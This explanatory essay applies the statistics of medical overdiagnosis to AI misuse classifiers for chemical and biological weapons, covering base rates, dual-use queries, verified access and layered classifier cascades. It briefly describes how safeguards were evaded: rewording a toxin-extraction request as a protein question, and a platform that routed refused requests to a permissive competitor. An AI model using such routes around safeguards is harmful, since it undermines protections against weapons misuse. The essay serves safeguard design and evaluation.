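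A large study of the British breast screening programme found low rates of overdiagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* lists several reasons why such studies disagree. Researchers differ on whether to count ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), how long to follow women after screening stops, how to adjust for lead time and which denominator to use. Stopping follow-up too soon inflates the estimate because some cancers that screening would have found early have not yet been diagnosed in the control group.

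A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether AI could improve mammography. In one group, software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without. The false positive rates were nearly equal, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

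*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also reports the cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

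The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 65 may be dangerous cancers that would have surfaced later, or they may be overdiagnosed. The trial has not run long enough to show which.

The higher sensitivity doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. If the AI had found 76 extra harmless cancers and prevented no later ones, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

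The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, radiologists interviewed by Hall (2026) cautioned that the trial covered only one round of screening. If the group without AI has more cancers in later rounds, many of the extra ones were found early.

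### Requests that break the rules but lead nowhere

If a student asks out of curiosity how to make a nerve agent, a classifier is correct to flag the exchange because the request breaks the rules. But blocking the answer doesn't prevent an attack if the student would never have tried to make the agent. Someone with bad intentions but no laboratory is like a patient who dies of something else before the detected disease causes harm, because the lack of a laboratory would have stopped the plan anyway.

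In the running example, the classifier flags 5,090 exchanges a day, of which 90 are harmful. Suppose that 1 in 100 of those 90 comes from someone who would act. The classifier then catches 0.9 real threats a day, and

flags per real threat = 1 / (precision × share who would act) = 5,090 / 0.9 ≈ 5,700.

If the share were 1 in 10, there would be about 570 flags for each real threat, and if it were 1 in 1,000, about 57,000. Nobody knows the true share, but it matters a lot because a better classifier can remove only some of these flags. At 1 in 100, even a classifier with no false alarms would raise 100 flags for each real threat. A company that has already allowed for harmless askers in its cost ratio should not discount for them again.

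Welch and Black suggest that doctors could reduce overdiagnosis by raising the threshold and ignoring small abnormalities. This may not work for output classifiers, because the score measures how clearly the content breaks the rules. A curious student's question can be worded exactly like an attacker's and get the same score. Welch and Black also suggest waiting to see whether an abnormality grows. A company does something similar when it requires several flags before banning a user.

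Length-time bias can also distort what a company learns from its flags. A hobbyist who tests the filter every day for a year gives the classifier hundreds of chances to flag the account, while an attacker who needs only two answers gives it two. Hobbyists will therefore be overrepresented among flagged accounts, and reviewers who study those accounts might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone who makes harmful requests is dangerous.

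### Broader rules and wider disease definitions

Doctors can also create more patients by widening the definition of a disease. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) reports that the panels that set these definitions typically widen them without evaluating the harm from overdiagnosis, and that many panel members have conflicts of interest. In prostate screening, some doctors argued for lowering the PSA level that leads to a biopsy from 4 to 2.5. Men with levels below 4 can indeed have cancer, but that doesn't show that finding those cancers would help them.

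A company widens its definition of harm when it adds topics to its classifier's constitution. Suppose a rule against synthesis instructions for nerve agents grows to cover detailed questions about how they affect the body. The number of harmful exchanges in the running example rises from 100 to 1,000 a day, but none of the new ones comes from someone who would act. With the same error rates, the classifier now catches 900 harmful exchanges and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Precision rises from 1.8% to about 15%, which would look like a large improvement on the company's dashboard, but the number of flags per real threat also rises, from 5,700 to about 6,600.

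Broader rules can still be worthwhile if attackers split their work into questions that the old rules allowed. The company would need evidence that some of the newly restricted requests come from people who would use the answers to cause harm.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Attackers, unlike tumours, change their behaviour in response to screening. Someone whose request is blocked may reword it or turn to another model, in which case catching a real threat prevents nothing. Others may be deterred from trying at all. If a classifier deterred nine attackers for each one it caught, it would stop one real threat for every 570 flags instead of one for every 5,700.

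Deterrence is a weak argument for lowering the threshold, however. Attackers can't see the threshold, so a small change probably has little effect on how many try. A reputation for blocking can also discourage toxicologists from asking questions, and counts of false alarms don't include the questions they never asked.

Unlike a harmless tumour, a person who would not act on a harmful answer can still cause harm indirectly. A hobbyist who gets a synthesis route from a chatbot may post it online, where someone else can use it. Whether a person would act also depends partly on what the model provides, since some people who would never spend months in a library might act if they could get the instructions in an afternoon.

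Cancer treatment can do much more harm than a blocked answer. A man overdiagnosed with prostate cancer may become incontinent or impotent from treatment for a tumour that would never have harmed him, and some infants overdiagnosed with neuroblastoma died of complications from treatment. The curious student loses only an answer that the company meant to withhold. A company could reasonably accept thousands of flags per real threat if each flag blocks a single answer, but not if each leads to a ban. Doctors now monitor many low-risk prostate cancers instead of operating, and a company can likewise monitor an account before closing it.

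The most serious difference is that companies often have no deaths to count. Researchers found that neuroblastoma screening didn't work when they compared deaths among all children, diagnosed or not. Mass attacks are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose a lower threshold reduced their frequency from one every 50 years to one every 100. The chance of no attack in ten years would be 82% at the old threshold and 90% at the new one, so ten years without an attack would be almost no evidence about which threshold was better.

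### What an outcome study would have to measure

For more common harms, such as fraud, a company could run something close to a screening trial. It would randomly assign accounts to two thresholds and count the harm done by everyone in each group from the day of assignment, including people the classifier never flagged. Starting the count at the first flag would bring back lead-time and length-time bias.

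The main outcome would be confirmed incidents, such as frauds that investigators traced to an account, not the number of blocked exchanges. By the catch-up test, if the lower threshold blocks 500 more accounts but the other group does not go on to commit more fraud, most of those extra blocks were probably overdiagnoses. Carter's argument implies that the study would also have to measure the harm from blocking, including work that legitimate users abandoned and worse answers from a fallback model.

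If 1 in 100,000 accounts is used for a confirmed fraud each year and the lower threshold halves that rate, such a study would need about 4.7 million accounts in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large providers have enough users, but tracing frauds back to accounts would be difficult.

Attackers who move between groups would also be a problem. In an American trial of prostate screening, many men in the control group had PSA tests anyway, which made an effect harder to detect. A fraudster blocked at one threshold can open a second account and be assigned to the other group, or go to a competitor. Assigning whole regions instead of accounts would reduce movement between groups, and announcing the thresholds would let the study measure deterrence. The company would need data from other providers to find out whether attackers had gone elsewhere.

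A company could not ethically release nerve-agent instructions to find out how much harm results. It could ask volunteers to attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without a model's help, which would measure how much the model's answers add to a person's ability. But such a study would not show what share of the people who ask for nerve-agent instructions would use them, and the figure of 5,700 flags per real threat depends on that share.

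## Scientific questions that serve both legitimate and harmful ends

Dual-use queries are requests whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates them with the example of growing a virus, which scientists have to do to make a live vaccine against it and an attacker has to do to release it. If a vaccine developer and an attacker send the same words, an output classifier gives both exchanges the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither.

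### The error that remains with a perfect classifier

Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges in the running example are about handling viruses, and 10 of those come from people planning an attack, who write exactly as legitimate researchers do. A threshold low enough to flag all 10,000 stops the 10 requests from attackers and 9,990 legitimate ones. If a higher threshold flags half of them because of chance differences in wording, it stops about 5 requests from attackers and 4,995 legitimate ones. The ROC curve for these exchanges is the diagonal, as it would be for random scores.

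Better training can't help a classifier separate legitimate requests from harmful ones when both use the same words. If 1 in 1,000 of the people who write those words is planning an attack, the most the classifier can learn from the text is that proportion. To minimize expected loss, the company should block all of these exchanges if it considers a missed harm at least 999 times as bad as a blocked legitimate request, and otherwise block none of them. Statisticians use the term "Bayes error" for the error that remains after the best possible use of the available information.

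Some attackers state a harmful aim instead of writing like researchers, and a classifier can recognize them. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), openly malicious people are often not very sophisticated. The attackers a classifier can identify by their wording therefore tend to be the less capable ones.

Disguising a request can make the answer less useful. In Sharma and colleagues' bug-bounty programme, some participants got past the safeguards by rewording a question about extracting a toxin as one about extracting a protein. The researchers believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. An attacker who can pass as a virologist gives up less of the answer's usefulness, because a virologist would ask the same question that the attacker needs answered.

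Sometimes the person asking doesn't know what the work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into the inner circle. Even a classifier that identified intent perfectly would have found no intent to harm among the scientists who hadn't been told.

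A company can also remove this error from its statistics by defining harm too broadly. If the classifier's constitution restricts all of virology, a blocked vaccine developer counts as a true positive, much as an overdiagnosed patient does. Anthropic describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its scope, so a classifier with this scope could block every virologist without recording a false positive.

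### Moving the threshold, rewriting the rules or checking identity

A company that blocks too many biologists can raise the threshold, rewrite the constitution or check users' identities. A higher threshold lets through the flagged exchanges with the lowest scores. Rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier changes which exchanges get high scores. An identity check adds information that the text doesn't contain.

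To compare them, suppose the service handles 100,000 biology exchanges a day. Of these, 90,000 are about health or schoolwork, and 10,000 are the research questions described above, including ten from attackers. Verified researchers send 8,000 of the research questions, including one of the ten from attackers.

| What the company blocks | Legitimate exchanges blocked | Attackers' exchanges blocked |
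|---|---|---|
| All biology | 99,990 | 10 |
| Research biology only, under new rules | 9,990 | 10 |
| Half of research biology, with a higher threshold | 4,995 | 5 |
| Research biology from unverified users only | 1,991 | 9 |

The new rules release 90,000 legitimate exchanges and none from attackers, but only because the example assumes that attackers never ask textbook questions. Raising the threshold after that releases the same fraction of attackers' exchanges as of researchers'. Exempting verified users releases 7,999 more legitimate exchanges and one from an attacker.

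Sharma and colleagues' experiments show that the rules about what counts as harmless can greatly affect detection. Their chemical-weapons constitution lists harmless topics, including chromatography, food preservation and "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons. Training classifiers with examples written from this list improved detection of jailbreaks by over 40%. Such examples can improve detection because they teach a classifier to score ordinary chemistry lower, so the company can lower the threshold without raising more false alarms.

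Removing any one kind of example from the harmless list also lowered performance, whether it was harmless chemistry, harmless talk about other subjects, or harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. In early experiments, the researchers reduced false positives by finding topics that the classifier refused too often, adding them to the harmless list, and retraining.

Classifiers with narrower rules block fewer requests. Classifiers covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, while classifiers built with similar methods but covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Some training details also differed, so the scope of the rules may not explain the whole gap.

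Anthropic changed its cybersecurity rules in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. That part didn't require a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic now permits work that it used to restrict.

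Rules can't always separate medicine from weapons, however, because the same substances can be relevant to both. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. The CIA once stockpiled saxitoxin for suicide and assassination, and researchers use it to study nerve signals. Restricting these toxins would block pharmacologists, but if the rule exempts pharmacology, people can get around it by phrasing harmful requests as pharmacology questions.

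### How a low overall rate hides a high one

Legitimate researchers also suffer from errors that a better classifier could avoid, and a company's overall false positive rate may barely register them. The overall rate is a weighted average,

FPR = *w*₁ FPR₁ + *w*₂ FPR₂ + …,

where *w*ₖ is the share of harmless exchanges in field *k* and FPRₖ is the false positive rate in that field. A field with a small share hardly affects the total. With an overall rate of 0.05%, a classifier could block every harmless exchange in a field that makes up 0.05% of the traffic, provided it made no mistakes anywhere else.

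Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless material.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| MMLU chemistry, a set of school and college exam questions | 1.50% |
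| GPQA chemistry, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

The increase for people chatting about chemistry was about nine times that for users in general. The classifiers blocked more than one in four graduate-level questions.

Suppose that 10,000 of each day's harmless exchanges in the running example are about advanced chemistry and that the classifier flags 26% of them. Those 2,600 false alarms are just over half of the day's 5,000, but they fall on only 0.1% of the traffic. The classifier blocks a chemist who asks 20 such questions a day about five times, while everyone else averages one false alarm in about 4,200 exchanges. Working chemists probably ask easier questions than those in GPQA, so 26% may be too high for them. The company would have to measure the rate on their actual requests to know.

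The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured is an average over all traffic. Their probe flagged more harmless science requests than other classifiers that had the same flag rate on WildChat. A company that wants to protect scientists from false flags therefore needs a separate limit for each field, set using harmless requests from that field.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the harmless chemistry questions at the same detection rate, which supports this explanation. But the researchers compared them at a detection rate of only 20%, and the improvement may be smaller at a setting that catches nearly all attacks. Better understanding should help most with questions that only look dangerous, such as a hard exam problem about a reaction mechanism, but it can't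 help with a question that a weapon maker would ask in the same words.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, almost all biology queries fell back to a weaker model from the company's Opus series.

Users complained soon after the launch, and not only about biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that much of the anger was about hidden limits on AI research, which Anthropic agreed to make visible within about a day. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash over rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quoted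 a user's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and mentioned sessions that stopped mid-task. These reports show that people were annoyed, but they don't measure how much work biologists lost.

Anthropic had expected many false positives and gave several reasons for accepting them. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company's tests indicated that it could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. US intelligence agencies believed that several states probably had active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic also wrote that misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic.

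Anthropic also argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument for a temporary block, because the broad block left biologists no worse off than a delay would have. They would have had to use the weaker model either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. The argument is weaker if a narrower classifier was already good enough. Anthropic had used narrower ones on earlier models, mostly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach for models that could assist with a wide range of complex research.

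A fallback to a weaker model still gives the user an answer, so a biologist and an attacker both lose only the extra help the stronger model would have given.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten its constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, which is a measure of fallbacks, not mistakes. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and help health professionals with more clinical tasks.

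Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that runs from clearly benign content to clearly harmful content, with dual-use content in between. The diagram includes a "safety margin" just on the benign side of the dual-use content, where the classifier blocks content that is very likely benign. A margin like this follows from a high cost ratio. It also protects against classifier errors, because the classifier can still block a dual-use question that it mistakes for a slightly more benign one.

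At launch, the margin covered most benign biology. Anthropic could have narrowed it by raising the threshold, but that would also have let through the dual-use questions with the lowest scores. In its announcement, Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign questions from dual-use ones and doesn't mention changing the threshold.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked after the August update. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and Fable 5.1, released in September, also sent such work to Opus models. The update changed little for researchers in these fields because Anthropic had restricted their questions deliberately.

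The announcement gives the 85% figure but none for missed harm. Anthropic writes only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. On the launch page for Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeats the 85%, this time for benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, and promises robust protection, but gives no figure for the share of harmful biology requests the safeguards catch.

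A classifier that blocks nearly all biology will miss few harmful requests that are openly about biology, so the narrower one probably misses more. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many more. Suppose the original classifier sent 100,000 exchanges a day to the weaker model and the new one sends 15,000. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the change is worthwhile as long as no more than eight of the 85,000 released exchanges are harmful. If a miss is a million times as bad, even one harmful exchange outweighs the benefit of fewer false alarms.

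### Verified access as a change of base rate

A company that knows who is asking can use a different base rate for each group. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 research exchanges came from an attacker. Once verified researchers have a separate route, attackers account for 1 in 8,000 exchanges on that route and about 1 in 222 of the rest.

If missing a harmful exchange is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a legitimate one, the company should flag exchanges with a likelihood ratio of at least about 8 for verified users and about 0.22 for unverified users, so the evidence against a verified user has to be about 36 times as strong. If attackers and researchers use the same words, the likelihood ratio is 1, which falls between the two thresholds, so the company should answer verified users and block everyone else.

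The harm of a missed attack relative to a wrongful block may also differ between the groups. Blocking a professional drug developer probably does more harm than blocking a curious student, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for verified users. But an attacker with a laboratory and years of training can do far more harm with an answer. If a miss is 36 times as bad when the attacker is a verified researcher, the extra harm cancels out the lower base rate among verified users, and both groups should have the same threshold.

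Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program comes close to this scheme. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The programme gives approved life scientists Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, and keeps the other safeguards in place. As of September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for access to advanced capabilities through the programme. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse that no single exchange reveals.

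OpenAI also screens organizations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization and a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI about any suspected unauthorized access or misuse within 24 hours. These conditions can lower the base rate further by deterring misuse, and they let the organization notice things OpenAI can't see.

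OpenAI launched a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) states that eligible organizations worldwide have been able to get it through trusted access since September.

### Unaffiliated researchers and insiders

Verification helps only researchers who can get it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but OpenAI offers the programme to select institutions that have service agreements with it. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, also from OpenAI, lists academic labs at US universities and organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements as eligible for that model. An independent scientist, or a student at a small university abroad, may have the same legitimate question and no way to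 qualify.

Anthropic offers free and discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but a lab can join only through a principal investigator, or someone of equivalent rank, at an academic or nonprofit institution. Even then, biologists and chemists on the plan remain on Opus models.

Verified access can make things worse for users who remain unverified. In the example, the chance that an unverified research question comes from an attacker rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 222, because most of the legitimate researchers have moved to verified access. This higher rate justifies a lower threshold for everyone who remains, although no individual among them has become more dangerous. A company could limit this effect by accepting other evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as a supervisor's confirmation or a record of published work, but attackers could try to fake each new kind of evidence.

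One source in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) proposes tiered access to biological data, with the datasets most open to misuse reserved for legitimate scientists. The article also warns that restricting public access could slow scientific progress. Tiered access would reduce this problem only for scientists who qualify.

Insiders pose the opposite problem, because they pass the checks. An identity check can confirm that a virologist works at a real institute, but not what the virologist or the institute will do with the answers. Thousands of applicants from an organization like Biopreparat could have sincerely described their work as defensive. OpenAI's insider controls are useful against a rogue employee, but an institution running a weapons programme has no reason to report misuse.

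### Research that Anthropic could not classify

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not claim that any of them intended harm. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | The classifier blocked the requests |
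| Planning and analysis of experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers kept the researcher off stronger models, so the work went ahead on two weak ones |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimizing them | The work went largely unimpeded |
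| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The work went largely unimpeded |

Each project had a plausible benefit. The bird flu research could help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain early, and the venom project aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants. The orthopoxvirus application proposed deleting a gene to weaken a virus, but knowing which gene matters would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that gene's effect.

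Anthropic let the two toxin projects through by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from building known weapons, and both projects involved experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

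The cases are good evidence that classifiers are not enough on their own. Anthropic's investigators had far more information than the text of one exchange. The bird flu researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the chikungunya application pointed to a military research institute. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company still could not determine whether the research was legitimate or nefarious. A more accurate classifier or a human reviewer would have the same difficulty.

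The evidence that verification would solve the problem is weaker. The users were working scientists, some with state funding, so a check of their credentials alone might have approved them. Their location and how they had connected set them apart. They had evaded Anthropic's ban on service in certain regions, which the company gave as its reason for closing the accounts in both toxin cases. A laboratory in a permitted country could have asked the same questions without breaking that rule.

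An institution's location is also an imprecise guide to the purpose of its research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking all such institutions would stop a few worrying projects along with many harmless ones, so screening by institution instead of by exchange would still produce false positives.

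The chikungunya request also led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Its developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days and later changed the service to send biology questions directly to more permissive models. For these users, blocking a request on Claude prevented only the additional harm Claude's answer could have enabled beyond the other model's.

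## Screening in layers

A company can run two classifiers on the same exchange and combine their results. If it blocks only what both flag, it raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer harmful exchanges than with either classifier alone. If it blocks whatever either one flags, it catches more harmful exchanges but raises more false alarms. The size of these changes depends on how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

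### Two classifiers with independent or correlated errors

Call the true positive rates of the two classifiers *T*₁ and *T*₂, and their false positive rates *F*₁ and *F*₂. If their errors are independent, requiring both to flag gives

true positive rate = *T*₁*T*₂, false positive rate = *F*₁*F*₂,

and letting either flag gives

true positive rate = 1 − (1 − *T*₁)(1 − *T*₂), false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂).

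Any two useful classifiers agree more often than chance because both tend to flag harmful exchanges. Their errors are independent if, among harmful exchanges, a miss by one does not make the other more likely to miss, and the same is true of false alarms among harmless exchanges.

In practice, errors are usually correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between the two verdicts on harmful exchanges, counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0. The share of harmful exchanges that both classifiers flag is then

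*T*₁*T*₂ + *C*, where *C* = ρ√[*T*₁(1 − *T*₁)*T*₂(1 − *T*₂)],

and the share that at least one flags is 1 − (1 − *T*₁)(1 − *T*₂) − *C*. The same formulas apply to harmless exchanges, with *F* in place of *T* and a separate correlation.

The next table shows the results of combining two classifiers in the running example of 10 million exchanges a day. Each classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones.

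| Rule | Correlation of errors | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | – | 90 | 5,000 |
| Both must flag | 0 | 81 | 2.5 |
| Both must flag | 0.5 | 85.5 | 2,500 |
| Either may flag | 0 | 99 | 10,000 |
| Either may flag | 0.5 | 94.5 | 7,500 |

Correlation pulls both rules back toward the results of a single classifier. At a correlation of 1, the second classifier would add nothing.

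When false alarms are rare, even a small correlation between two classifiers' errors can greatly increase the number of false alarms they share. Suppose one classifier flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges, another flags 0.1%, and the system raises an alarm only when both flag the same exchange. With 10 million harmless exchanges a day, independent errors would produce 550 false alarms, but a correlation of 0.06 would produce about 4,900. The correlation can't exceed 0.13 here, which it reaches when the looser classifier also flags every harmless exchange that the stricter one flags.

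Both classifiers tend to flag the same harmless exchanges because some look more suspicious than others. Both are likely to flag a virologist's question, for example, especially if the company trained them on examples from the same constitution. They also tend to miss the same harmful exchanges, for the same reasons and because attackers look for wording that gets past the whole system.

### A two-stage cascade

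In a cascade, the second classifier sees only what the first one flags. The company can then avoid estimating the correlation by measuring the second classifier's error rates on the exchanges that reach it. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 5.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage flags 92% of the harmful and 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives. The overall rates are

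true positive rate = 98% × 92% ≈ 90%,

false positive rate = 5.5% × 0.9% ≈ 0.05%,

whether or not the errors are correlated. This is the operating point of the running example.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 98 | 550,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 90 | 4,950 | 1 in 56 |

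The base rate is about 18 times as high at the second stage as at the first, but the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are harder to classify. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore be too low an estimate for this stage.

The first stage's misses limit the whole system. Two of the 100 harmful exchanges never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second classifier would catch only 98. If the first stage caught 85%, no second stage could bring the total back to 90%. The company can raise the limit by lowering the first threshold, but it then has to run the second classifier more often. The average computing cost per exchange is

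cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each classifier once and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage sends on.

Laboratories test for HIV in a similar way. They run a sensitive test on every blood sample and a second test only on samples that react to the first. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 low-risk donors, 30 are infected. The first test detects all 30 but also wrongly reacts to 0.5% of the others, or about 500 people, so only about 6% of the reactive samples come from infected donors. If the second test also detects all 30 and clears 99% of the 500, five false positives remain, and 30 of the 35 positive results are correct.

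The second HIV test has to work differently from the first, because repeating the first could produce the same false reaction. The second test can't correct the first test's misses, because the laboratory runs it only after a positive result. Someone infected a few days ago may test negative and can be tested again some weeks later, but an AI company can't take back an answer that a user has already read.

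### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first stage of the system that Anthropic described in January 2026 needs almost no extra computing. As Claude writes, a linear probe computes a score from a weighted sum of Claude's activations. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or roughly 1 in 110 of those the probe sent on. The 98% and 92% in the example above are invented.

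The second classifier doesn't decide alone. The system converts each score *s* to a logit, *z* = ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)], and calculates

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Combining the scores differs from requiring both classifiers to flag. Suppose that each classifier alone would flag at a score of 0.5, and that the combined system flags when the final logit is above 0. If the probe gives an exchange 0.99 and the second classifier gives it 0.20, the final logit is about 1.9 and the system flags it. If the probe gives 0.30 and the second classifier 0.95, the final logit is about 0.9 and the system flags that exchange too, provided 0.30 is high enough for the probe to send it to the second classifier. Requiring both to flag would have let both exchanges through, because in each case one classifier's score was below 0.5.

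Adding logits makes sense under Bayes' rule. When two classifiers' errors are independent, the likelihood ratios of their scores multiply, so the logarithms add. If each logit rises in step with the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, a sum with nearly equal weights ranks exchanges in nearly the best possible order. A rule based only on whether each classifier flagged the exchange discards the strength of each score.

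The benefit of adding scores also depends on correlation. For two equally good classifiers with normally distributed scores, each separating harmful from harmless exchanges by *d* standard deviations, the average of the two separates them by

*d*√[2 / (1 + ρ)],

where ρ is now the correlation between the scores within each group. With *d* = 4 and a false positive rate of 0.05%, one classifier catches 76% of harmful exchanges. Averaging it with another catches 79% if the correlation is 0.9, 91% if it is 0.5 and 99% if it is 0.

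Cunningham and colleagues saw this pattern in about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the Haiku-based classifier than the scores of two external classifiers (separate models that read the text) were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let the fewest attacks through, fewer even than the pair of external classifiers, which needs more computing. Anthropic suggests one reason is that an attacker can craft text that tricks the model's final output but has more difficulty manipulating its internal states.

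The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. They also measured the correlations only on attempted attacks. The correlations help explain why the combination misses fewer attacks, but they don't show whether the probe and the external classifier raise false alarms on the same scientists.

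### What the layers saved and how well they held up

The next table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
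|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Moving from a single exchange classifier to the first cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Much of that saving didn't come from layering, because the newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself. In this cascade, running the first classifier took about a third as much compute as running the second, and the first sent on about 10% of traffic. The first stage's share works out to about 77% of the total compute, so the obvious next step was to make that stage more efficient.

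A probe needs far less computing than a separate classifier. The researchers calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. According to Anthropic, the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original Constitutional Classifiers.

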